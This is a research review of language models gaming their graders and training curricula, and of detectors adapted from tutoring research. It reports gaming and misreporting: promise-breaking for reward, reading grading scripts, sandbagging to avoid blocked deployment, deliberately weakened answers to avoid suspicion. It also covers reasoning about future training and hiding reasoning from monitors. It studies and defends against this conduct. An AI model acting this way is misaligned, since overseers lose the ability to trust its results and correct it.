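Højmark and his colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to measure, because a reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

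1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. The difference in behavior shows whose preference the model follows.

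The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model couldn't have copied its behavior from them. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe the prompt or might recognize it as a test.

The researchers first tried the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified the right authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

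They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's training, again without safety training. The first experiments tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

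Another experiment set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. This is still strong evidence of reward-seeking, because OpenAI's leadership supposedly preferred finishing the task in that condition. But the figures come from unfinished checkpoints in a scenario built to force a conflict, so they are weak evidence of how often the released model would break a promise.

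Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. When choosing between coding styles, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the version trained to cheat shifted by 15 points and the original by 2. Training in one kind of cheating seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general, which suggests one way that unplanned exploitation could lead to more deliberate gaming.

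Early and late o3 checkpoints also opened grading scripts or searched for them, in up to a third of samples on the tests designed to measure reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR, an independent evaluator, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A model that searches for a scoring rule could presumably search for a curriculum's rule in the same way. But both findings come from evaluations, and neither involves an attempt to influence later training.

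### Thinking about the update

To game its training on purpose, a model has to consider how the reward will change it, which it doesn't need to do just to please its grader. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports what may be the closest observation so far to this reasoning. While reading transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Højmark and Newman noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models. It might reason that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and take that into account when deciding what to do.

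Nobody had prompted this, and the environments didn't mention training. In the examples, the goals GLM-5.3 was protecting appeared to be ones its developers would approve of. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, but they observed the model only after training, so they could not watch the habit develop.

Jang and colleagues found that leading models could reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They reasoned this way more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when their instructions stated it. However, they had little tendency to act on the strategies they worked out.

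### Sandbagging

A model would most likely need to sandbag to get easier tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report on a test in which a model answers questions after learning that a high score will block its deployment. o3 sandbagged in 1.7% of samples at the end of the training stage they studied, and the released model did so in 10.8%. They think its behavior was at least partly a response to the stated consequences, because it persisted when researchers varied the test in many ways.

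In a second version, a low score blocked deployment instead. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased during training only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly. This is close to an experiment that could reveal deliberate gaming, except that the stated consequence is about deployment rather than later tasks.

Some sandbagging has a less strategic explanation. In a comment on earlier work, Højmark describes a related model that often tried to work out what a test was for and how to pass it. In the sandbagging test, it often concluded that it was supposed to perform poorly, and did. That model had misread the question while trying to get a good score, but its log would look much like that of a model protecting itself.

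Other cases are harder to explain as a misreading. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports evidence that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic documented a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." Avoiding suspicion is a different aim from getting easier tasks, but both require a similar willingness to do worse now to influence what happens later.

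### How training removes a habit

A model that fails on purpose during training is practicing a behavior that training is supposed to remove. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) divide the removal of an unwanted behavior into five stages. Suppose a model has a habit of giving up on long geometry problems that it could solve:

1. Opportunity: training has to include some long geometry problems.
2. Lapse: the model has to depart from its habit at least occasionally, in this case by finishing a problem.
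3. Change in reward: finishing has to earn more than giving up.
4. Update: the training algorithm has to turn that difference into a change in the weights.
5. Generalization: the change has to carry over to other long geometry problems.

The habit can survive if any stage fails, and ordinary flaws in the setup can make each one fail. A curriculum that filters by solve rate drops the problems a model always fails, so it could remove the ones that would correct the habit. An unreliable judge may give finished and abandoned solutions about the same score. Many training setups also penalize the model for moving far from its starting version, which helps preserve any habit it started with. The model may also learn to finish long problems about circles but still give up on long problems about triangles.

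The second and third stages combine in a simple formula. Brown and colleagues sum up the third stage as the covariance between the reward and the tendency to show the behavior. If a habit appears in a share $q$ of attempts and lowers the average reward by $d$, the size of that covariance is

$$q(1-q)\,d$$

If a habit lowers reward by 0.5, the training pressure against it is 0.125 when it appears half the time and about 0.005, roughly a twenty-fifth as much, when it appears 99% of the time. In GRPO, only 8% of groups of eight rollouts would include one without the more consistent habit. The same applies to a habit the model has never thought about.

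Brown and colleagues developed this account after a misleading result. They had set up agents to sandbag in debates between AI models, and the sandbagging survived reinforcement learning. This looked like successful resistance, but the agents made many mistakes, lost reward for them, and had their weights updated. The updates failed at the last stage, because improvement on one group of questions no longer carried over to the others. The agents were trying to sandbag, but their skill at it didn't preserve the behavior. So even if a model intends to resist training and its behavior survives, the intention may not be the reason.

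Jang and colleagues found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning by underperforming can keep underperforming through later rounds of it. This shows that models can resist successfully, but it isn't evidence that they tend to, since the researchers trained them to do it.

### Why traits spread

Reinforcement learning can also make an unwanted trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures cause this. Most earlier arguments about why traits spread were qualitative. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying those pressures, and reports verifying it in several training setups.

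For an adaptive curriculum, such measurements might show whether early failure was becoming more common and why. Developers would not need to determine whether the model had a plan, because selection can spread a trait either way. Once they know which pressure is responsible, they can change it, whereas penalizing the visible behavior may just teach the model to hide it.

### The newest models cheat less

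In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how often AI agents find shortcuts that fool the scoring system. It runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra found such shortcuts in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

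This is good news for anyone deploying these agents, and it counts against the idea that more training inevitably produces more cheating. It is weaker evidence about deliberate gaming, because a model that seeks reward will also stop cheating if it believes the grader penalizes cheating. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, mostly kept its promises when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

Apollo Research ran into this problem in September, when it tested an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, its output mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

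### The case that it is near

Most of the components of deliberate curriculum gaming already exist in some model. Models reason about their graders more as reinforcement learning continues, and at least one considers the effects of training without being asked. Others have underperformed in tests because of consequences they expected. Anyone who expects deliberate gaming soon need only assume that these components will come together in one model as training grows.

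There is reason to expect deliberate gaming, because working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly all tasks, while a trick for one kind of task is useless on the next. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it starts out very rare. Developers are expanding reinforcement learning and adding more environments. Future models will probably have been trained on published papers about adaptive curricula, so a model might guess the rule for choosing tasks even if its prompt doesn't include it.

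Developers also can't be confident that they would notice a model gaming its training. In a test where o3 could falsify records, safety training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its old reasons.

### The case that it is remote

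The best argument against deliberate gaming is that reward-seeking gives a model no reason to steer its curriculum. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as choosing whatever leads to more reward in the current training episode. Failing a task to get easier ones later would sacrifice that reward, so the more strongly such a model seeks reward, the less willing it should be to fail on purpose. To do so, it would have to care about something beyond the episode, such as its future reward or keeping its present goals. GLM-5.3's reasoning about updates hints that this can happen, but a few transcripts from one model are weak evidence.

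Training also discourages deliberate failure. GRPO gives it a negative advantage, and most current methods credit each attempt only with its own reward, so they don't reinforce failing for its effect on later tasks. The model would also have to fail often. Suppose it sandbagged at o3's rate of 10.8% on a problem it could always solve, in a curriculum that keeps problems with solve rates between 20% and 80%. It would fail two or more of eight rollouts only about a fifth of the time, so the curriculum would usually still drop the problem as too easy. To reliably influence its tasks, the model would need to arrive at the same plan in many separate rollouts, usually without memory of the others.

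*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether some of the published transcripts show metagaming at all, and cites OpenAI's own statement that successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the training OpenAI studied. Many of the transcripts come from odd scenarios designed to put a model under pressure, where it is reasonable to wonder about hidden tests.

For published curricula, the argument that deliberate gaming is a remote possibility is stronger than the argument against it. However, it rests mostly on how training assigns credit and on models' lack of memory between rollouts, and developers could change both for unrelated reasons. Limits on models' ability to reason about training are much less reassuring, since Jang and colleagues already found that they weren't the main obstacle.

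## Which detection ideas carry over to models?

Researchers have built several detectors for reward hacking and sandbagging in AI models, and some use much the same signals as detectors of students gaming tutoring systems. This table pairs four signals from tutoring with their counterparts in models.

| Signal in students | Counterpart in a model | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that come too fast for thought | A small part of the reasoning is already enough to earn the reward | Strong for planted loopholes in math, weaker for code |
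| Wrong answers to easy questions and right answers to hard ones | The same pattern across tasks | Caught most models told to change their behavior on some questions, missed most told to change it on all |
| Right answers only after hints | Success that disappears when the hint is missing or wrong | Clear in models trained with the answer in the prompt |
| Gaming that a coder recognizes in a replay | Cheating that a person or an AI judge recognizes in a transcript | Mixed, with a strong AI judge catching 45% to 63% of cases |

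Most of this evidence comes from misbehavior that researchers arranged, and none of it comes from a model steering its own curriculum.

### Effort

A two-second answer looks suspicious if most students need fifteen. The length of a model's response is a poor substitute for response time, because a model can take the answer from its prompt and still write a page of plausible working. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a horse that earns carrots by moving around a chessboard. The reference answer, 0, appears in front of the problem as if it were the problem's number. The model works out a net gain of 2 carrots, then concludes that the most the horse can earn is 0.

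Their method, TRACE, estimates how much of the reasoning the model needed:

1. Take a response that earned the reward, and cut off its chain of thought at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately. For math, the researchers sample five answers and record the share that earn the reward.
3. Plot that share against the percentage of the reasoning kept. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.
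4. Compare the score with the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. A higher score counts as hacking.

Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. An honest model might earn the reward 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time, which gives a score of about 0.28. A model that copies the answer from its prompt might earn it 80% of the time with no reasoning and 100% of the time at every later cut, which gives a score of about 0.98.

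To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained small models on tasks with planted loopholes:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer appears as the problem's number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Code | A full solution appears, with an instruction not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of cheating a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with answers in its prompts, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on math and the monitor about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

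Real training data would probably have loopholes in only some tasks. When Wang and colleagues put answers in about a quarter of the math prompts, the model still learned to use them, and TRACE scored above 0.8 once it did. Reasoning length, by contrast, changed in similar ways whether or not a model was hacking.

TRACE may also help developers find loopholes they don't know about. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it identified the planted answers. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had already told the model that hacking cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question. But the model failed to find the loophole when they grouped the responses by the monitor's judgments instead, so sorting by TRACE score did help.

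#### When the task is just easy

A high TRACE score can also mean that the task was easy. A model that knows the answer before reasoning will give the same answer wherever its reasoning is cut off, much as a student who knows the material answers quickly. Wang and colleagues saw models rely less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions, where a guess may be enough.

The threshold deals with part of this problem. Before training, a model earns most of its rewards on the easiest problems, so its average score already reflects normal effort on easy work. But problems that were hard at first become easy as the model learns, and a model that develops a habit of overlong reasoning will have higher scores on everything. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring that inflation on problems known to have no loophole. In their one experiment with GRPO, the honest model's score fell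 during training, so inflation isn't inevitable. An adaptive curriculum should make inflation less likely, because it replaces tasks as the model masters them.

TRACE has other blind spots. If the model exploits loopholes from the start, the threshold will be too high. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that discovered the "else" trick stopped writing out its reasoning, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut.

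TRACE's most important limitation for detecting curriculum gaming is that it looks for rewards that came too easily, so it can't detect a model that fails on purpose. A reversed version might, by checking whether the model often gives the right answer when its reasoning is cut off halfway but a wrong one at the end. This pattern could mean that the model is failing on purpose, but it could also mean that further reasoning led it to a wrong answer by mistake, as sometimes happens with students, so the method would need testing.

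### Answer patterns

A person-fit statistic measures how well a pattern of right and wrong answers matches what the estimated ability predicts. One of the most popular, $l_z$, dates from 1985. For each task $i$, let $X_i$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $P_i$ be the chance of success at the learner's estimated ability. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes the statistic in a form equivalent to

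$$l_z = \frac{\sum_i (X_i - P_i)\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\,w_i^2}}, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is positive for tasks the learner will probably get right and negative for tasks she will probably get wrong. A surprising result therefore lowers $l_z$, and an expected one raises it.

Suppose a student has success chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on five questions. Each question adds one of two amounts to the top of the fraction:

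| Chance of success | Weight | Amount if right | Amount if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.59 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.98 | 0.22 |

If she gets the first three right and the last two wrong (11100), the amounts add up to 1.13. The bottom of the fraction is 1.17, so $l_z$ is about 1.0. If she gets the first two wrong and the last three right (00111), the amounts add up to −5.5 and $l_z$ is about −4.7. Both patterns have three right answers, but the first has a 27% chance of occurring and the second about 1 in 2,800.

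The tester usually has to estimate ability from the same answers being checked, which makes gaming harder to detect. *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic* (Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues, 2007) simulated a 121-question test and replaced 18 of an average examinee's answers with ones that had a 20% chance of being right. With a cutoff meant to flag 5% of honest examinees, $l_z$ flagged 84% of the altered tests when it used the examinee's true ability and 53% when it used the estimate. The replacement answers had lowered the estimate, which made them look less surprising. Using an estimated ability also reduces the normal spread of $l_z$, so the usual cutoffs flag too few people. Sinharay gives a simpler derivation of a known correction for this.

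### Testing the statistic on models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied $l_z$ to language models. They first estimated the difficulty of questions in eight safety benchmarks from the responses of up to 192 models. They then used 196 harmful requests from one benchmark, counting a refusal as a right answer.

To create suspicious behavior, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, but the instruction made the models refuse more, which raised their scores. The experiment therefore tests whether $l_z$ can detect behavior put on for a test, which is related to hiding an ability but isn't the same. The researchers set the cutoff so that it flagged 10% of ordinary models.

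| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| On requests in its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

A model that is cautious on only some questions gives an odd mixture of answers, but one that is equally cautious on all of them looks much like an honest model with a stricter standard. Similarly, a model that held back evenly on every training task would look like a weaker model. One that failed only geometry would stand out more, if the test also covered other subjects.

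Uniform changes are easier to detect with an earlier measurement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model a 40-question test and compared the result with a stored estimate of its ability. This comparison caught 84% of the uniform runs. Flagging a model that failed either this comparison or the $l_z$ test caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind, but it produced more false alarms than $l_z$ alone, so those percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table. The researchers also warn that models following a prompt may be easier to catch than models that scheme on their own.

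Shuffling the options on a multiple-choice test shows whether a model is choosing answers by position or by content, just as it would with a student who always clicks the first box. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that a small Llama model favored certain answer positions when told to sandbag, but chose the positions about equally often when answering honestly. A more capable model could avoid this pattern by spreading its wrong answers evenly, and the method doesn't apply to tasks without answer options.

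### Why adaptive curricula weaken the statistic

When a task has a 50% chance of success, its weight is ln(1) = 0. If every task has even odds, all patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely, so $l_z$ can't distinguish between them. Many adaptive curricula aim for about this difficulty.

Tasks with close to even odds of success aren't much better. If the five success chances in the example were 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, the pattern 00111 would be only 3.4 times less likely than 11100. With the original chances, it was 756 times less likely.

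Armstrong and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. They replaced 24 of the 121 answers from an examinee with an ability of 1, and each replacement again had a 20% chance of being correct. When question difficulties ranged from −2.7 to 2.7, $l_z$ flagged 97% of these cases. When difficulties ranged from 1 to 2.7, it flagged 4%, hardly more than the 3% of honest examinees it flagged.

Checking the order of the answers can help. A cumulative-sum check starts at zero and, after each task, adds the actual result minus the expected one. To look for unexpected failures, the total is reset to zero whenever it becomes positive. Suppose a learner does ten tasks, each with a 50% chance of success. If she alternates between right and wrong, the sum never falls below −0.5. If she fails the first five and passes the rest, it reaches −2.5, although both records contain five successes. An honest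 learner would have a run of at least five failures in ten tasks about 11% of the time, so the check needs more than ten tasks.

van Krimpen-Stoop (2001), in *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing*, reports that cumulative sums detected misfit in adaptive tests better than other fit statistics. Tasks with partial credit may also make $l_z$ more usable. van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, found that with partial-credit scores, $l_z$ stayed close to a normal distribution for honest examinees, even in adaptive tests. That makes it easier to set a cutoff, but the result concerns honest examinees and doesn't show how well the statistic catches dishonest ones.

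Cumulative sums have a serious weakness in adaptive training. If a model keeps failing on purpose, the curriculum gives it easier tasks until it succeeds about half the time. Its results then match expectations, and the sum stops falling.

### Anchor tasks

An adaptive curriculum therefore needs some tasks that don't adapt. These anchor tasks are a fixed set that the model attempts at regular intervals, regardless of its recent results. They include the very easy and very hard tasks that $l_z$ needs, and they allow comparison with earlier results, much like the 40-question test. If developers don't train on the anchor tasks or use the results to choose later tasks, the anchor tasks also serve as a held-out test.

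Suppose 40 of the anchors are easy enough that the model normally solves each 95% of the time. Without sandbagging, it should fail about two, and it would fail six or more only 1.4% of the time. If it sandbagged 10.8% of the time, the rate for the released o3 in the deployment test, it would fail six or more about 59% of the time. Three checks would catch this at least once about 93% of the time. In the math training by Wang and colleagues, each step used 1,024 problems with five rollouts each, so 40 more attempts would add less than 1% to the computation even if the model took the anchors at every step.

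Anchor results depend on whether the model recognizes the anchors. If it can't tell them from ordinary tasks, a model that fails on purpose should fail some easy anchors too. If it recognizes them and answers them honestly, it will look more able on the anchors than in the curriculum. The hardest case is a model that recognizes the anchors, understands their purpose, and performs below its ability on everything from the first measurement, because there is then no honest record for comparison.

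A model could fail anchors without sandbagging, because training on one kind of task can make it worse at another. To help distinguish the two, a developer could try the same anchors in a setting that looks nothing like training. A model that has lost the skill should fail there too, while one that was holding back because of its training might do better. These uses of anchors are inferences from testing research and still need a trial in a real adaptive curriculum.

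### Dependence on help

Models are easier to test for dependence on help than students are. Once a student has seen the bottom-out hint for a step, she can't attempt that step as if she hadn't seen it. A researcher can give a model the same problem with no hint, the right hint or a wrong hint, and none of the attempts will affect the others.

Wang and colleagues used wrong hints to decide which responses were hacks. Their 3-billion-parameter model had learned to copy the hint, a number in front of each problem, and it failed when they removed or changed that number. A wrong hint is a stricter test than no hint because a model that can solve a problem but copies an answer whenever one is available would pass with no hint and fail with a wrong one.

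A model that follows a wrong hint may still be able to do the work. Students usually have good reason to trust their tutor's hints, and a model may likewise have learned to trust the information in its prompt. Success without the hint is better evidence of ability, while a wrong hint tests whether the model checks what it is told. Xia and colleagues' hint reliance measure quantifies this dependence on hints.

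Hint tests also need to account for difficulty, because a hint matters more on a hard problem. Comparing results over time is more informative. If success with hints keeps rising while success without them stays flat on the same problems, the model is probably learning to use the hints and little else.

### Labeled replays

People or AI models can read transcripts of a model's work much as coders read replays of a student's log. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested AI judges on 517 human-checked coding transcripts covering 54 kinds of reward hack. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several to compare.

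The improvement fits the suggestion that people labeling student replays should also see how other students handled the same step. Detection also changed with the ratio of honest to hacked transcripts in the group, so a judge tested on groups with many hacks may perform differently when hacks are rare.

The judges had more trouble detecting hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the form of the code. Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in math. When the prompt gave the answer as 3×3+3 instead of 12, the model took longer to learn to exploit the hint, but the monitor caught the exploit more easily because the model had to write out the arithmetic. Copying an answer directly leaves less written evidence, so the simplest kind of hint abuse may be the hardest to find by reading.

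Detectors trained on labeled examples can do much better. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), the best detector of reward hacking in code had an AUC of 0.998 when it compared hacked and honest attempts at the same problem. This comparison is a useful precaution because a detector could otherwise score well just by learning which problems models tend to hack. A much simpler detector with 22 features scored 0.985.

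These scores look far better than those of the gaming detectors for students, but the comparison is a little unfair because people who label student data disagree about what counts as gaming, while a program can often tell whether code has exploited a test. A high score on familiar kinds of hacking also doesn't show that a detector will recognize new ones. Most of the gaming detectors trained on 2005 data failed on students from 2021, so a developer who changes the training environments should expect to label new transcripts too.

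### False alarms when gaming is rare

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if gaming is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of gamed runs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, roughly the performance of $l_z$ in its weakest result on selective caution. In 10,000 runs, its alarms would break down as follows:

| Share of runs gamed | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
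|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 7% | 560 | 930 | 38% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |

The middle row is close to the rate of gaming the expert found in the algebra clips. If 1% of runs are gamed, more than nine out of ten alarms are wrong. For half the alarms to be correct at that rate, the detector would have to catch 80% of gamed runs while flagging only about 0.8% of honest ones.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. A wrong-hint test might also catch 80% of gamed runs and flag 10% of honest ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, applying it to the 1,070 alarms in the first row would leave 64 correct alarms and 99 false ones. About 39% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the two tests together would miss 36 of the 100 gamed runs. Real detectors probably share some mistakes. For example, an easy task can lead both TRACE and a judge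 reading the transcript to flag an honest model.

Developers can tell whether gaming is becoming more common by watching the overall alarm rate, even if they can't tell which runs were gamed. With the same detector, a rise in gaming from 1% to 10% of runs would raise the alarm rate from 10.7% to 17%. Over 10,000 independent runs, chance variation is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the rise would be obvious even though most individual alarms would still be wrong.

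But the alarm rate can also rise because the tasks have changed, as with the algebra tutor's drop-down menus, and an adaptive curriculum changes its tasks constantly. Running the same detector on the anchor tasks would help separate the two causes, since those tasks stay the same while the model changes.

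## What happens when a detector is acted on?

When a tutoring program flags possible gaming, it can make the student wait for hints, warn her, or assign the practice she skipped. Researchers have tried all three, with mixed results. A developer who detects gaming in a model can also remove the reward for it, so that training changes the model directly. That can reduce gaming, but it can also teach the model to game in ways the detector misses.

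### Slower help

By 2005, the Cognitive Tutors paused before showing a bottom-out hint, but nobody seemed to have tested whether pausing helped. In *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, Murray and VanLehn (2005) studied 60 students who used a calculus tutor and were new to the material. They asked 27 of the students to request help only if they really needed it, warned them that it would be slow, and made them wait ten seconds for it. The other 33 got help immediately.

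The discouraged students asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times for the others, but they learned no more overall. Among the 28 students with the lowest scores on a first test, the discouraged ones gained 4.9 points out of 28, while the others gained 1.8. With 14 students in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

A few students also found a way around the delay. The tutor volunteered help about half the time when a student selected a new step, so they selected a step, canceled it and selected it again until help appeared, which takes two tries on average. Baker's *Closing the Loop* cites the study as a sign that delays lead students to new ways of gaming. A few cases in one small study are weak evidence for that, but slowing down one route to an answer makes the other routes more attractive.

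### Warnings and visible records

Walonoski and Heffernan (2006), in *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, tried two remedies in ASSISTments. The first was a pop-up message, which appeared after a student had made three wrong attempts in a row, or opened the bottom-out hint, on at least three steps. Students mostly ignored it. After 88% of the 1,664 warnings about hints, the student's next action was to ask for another hint. After 92% of the 2,262 warnings about guessing, the next action was another attempt, and 55% of those attempts were wrong. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who stopped to think would also enter an answer next.

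The second remedy was a chart, always on screen, that plotted every action as a colored dot. Correct first attempts appeared as green dots at the top, and bottom-out hints as red dots at the bottom. Walonoski and Heffernan hoped that students would behave better if a teacher could see their record at a glance. They also hoped to avoid an "arms race," since the chart imposed no restrictions for students to work around.

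To test the two remedies together, they switched them on for one group partway through the study and off for another:

| Group | Gaming score per day before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies off, then on (57 students) | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Remedies on, then off (70 students) | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Walonoski and Heffernan emphasize that the score fell further in the first group (p = 0.08). But that group also started higher, and the second group's score fell by a larger percentage (78% compared with 71%). The researchers suggest that students who had learned not to game did not start again once the remedies were gone. That would explain a score that stayed low, but not a 78% fall. Something else probably changed for both groups. The experiment also did not measure learning.

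### Giving back the skipped practice

The most encouraging result comes from the 2006 study by Baker and colleagues. When their detector found that a student had gamed part of a lesson, the tutor gave her extra exercises on that part. An animated dog also looked pleased when she worked and upset when she gamed. According to a review by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, these responses significantly reduced gaming and improved scores on a final test, compared with a control group.

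The study can't separate the effect of the dog from that of the exercises. But the exercises have an advantage over delays and warnings, because a student who games a step no longer avoids the work. Baker notes that systems that detect and respond to gaming have taken a long time to build and are hard to extend to new lessons.

### Different software

Vanacore and colleagues looked at whether students who game would do better with a different program, using data from an experiment that randomly assigned 1,976 seventh-grade students to four programs for nine half-hour sessions. One was ASSISTments with immediate hints and feedback. Another had the same problems but withheld all help until the end of each problem set. The other two were the algebra games From Here to There! and DragonBox.

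Only students with immediate help could game in the usual ways. The researchers applied the 13 expert patterns to their logs, then used test scores, attitudes and other background information to estimate how much the rest would have gamed. The table compares each program with immediate help, in standard deviations of the final test score:

| Program | Effect on an average student | Effect on a student very inclined to game |
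|---|---|---|
| Delayed help | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| DragonBox | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| From Here to There! | +0.01 | −0.07 |

Only about 5% of students were more inclined to game than the student in the last column. Delaying help therefore probably hurt most students and helped only those most inclined to game, if it helped anyone. The games had different effects, so turning a lesson into a game is not a remedy on its own. Vanacore and colleagues suspect that the abstract goals of From Here to There! frustrated the students most likely to game. All these effects are small, and the differences between the two columns are uncertain.

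One proposal is to withhold immediate help only while a student is gaming, so that other students still get it. But if the detector raises many false alarms, the system would also withhold hints from stuck students, who need them most.

Blocking answers had a side effect in a newer tutor too. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon et al., 2026) describes live experiments with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's language-model tutor. One experiment limited the guidance that a math-checking component passed to the tutor. The tutor then gave away final answers 85.5% less often, but students' cognitive engagement, as rated by another language model, fell by 18%. The researchers think this happened because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. They do not report a significant change in their main measure of success, which is whether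 students get the next question right without help.

### Why penalties are riskier for models

A student can ignore a warning, but a penalty in reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Suppose a model makes eight rollouts on a problem. Two solve it honestly, two fail, and four game it. The detector catches two of the gamed rollouts, which lose their reward. Four of the eight rollouts earn 1, so the average is 0.5, and the advantages are:

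| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest successes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Two gamed, not caught | 1 | +0.5 |
| Two gamed, caught | 0 | −0.5 |
| Two failures | 0 | −0.5 |

If luck alone decides which gamed rollouts escape detection, the pushes for and against gaming cancel out, while honest work becomes more likely. But if gamed rollouts escape because the model wrote less about the shortcut, training will reinforce writing less about it, even if the model doesn't know that the detector exists.

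OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model monitored a coding agent's chain of thought, and the agent lost reward if its reasoning revealed cheating. The penalized agent cheated less than an unpenalized one, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. A monitor that also read the code would presumably have caught more.

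A model can also learn concealment without any penalty. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on documents about hiding product defects from customers. Some documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found concealment. None gave examples of disguised reasoning. The model denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. Further training reversed both the denials and the disguised reasoning.

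#### What decides between honesty and evasion

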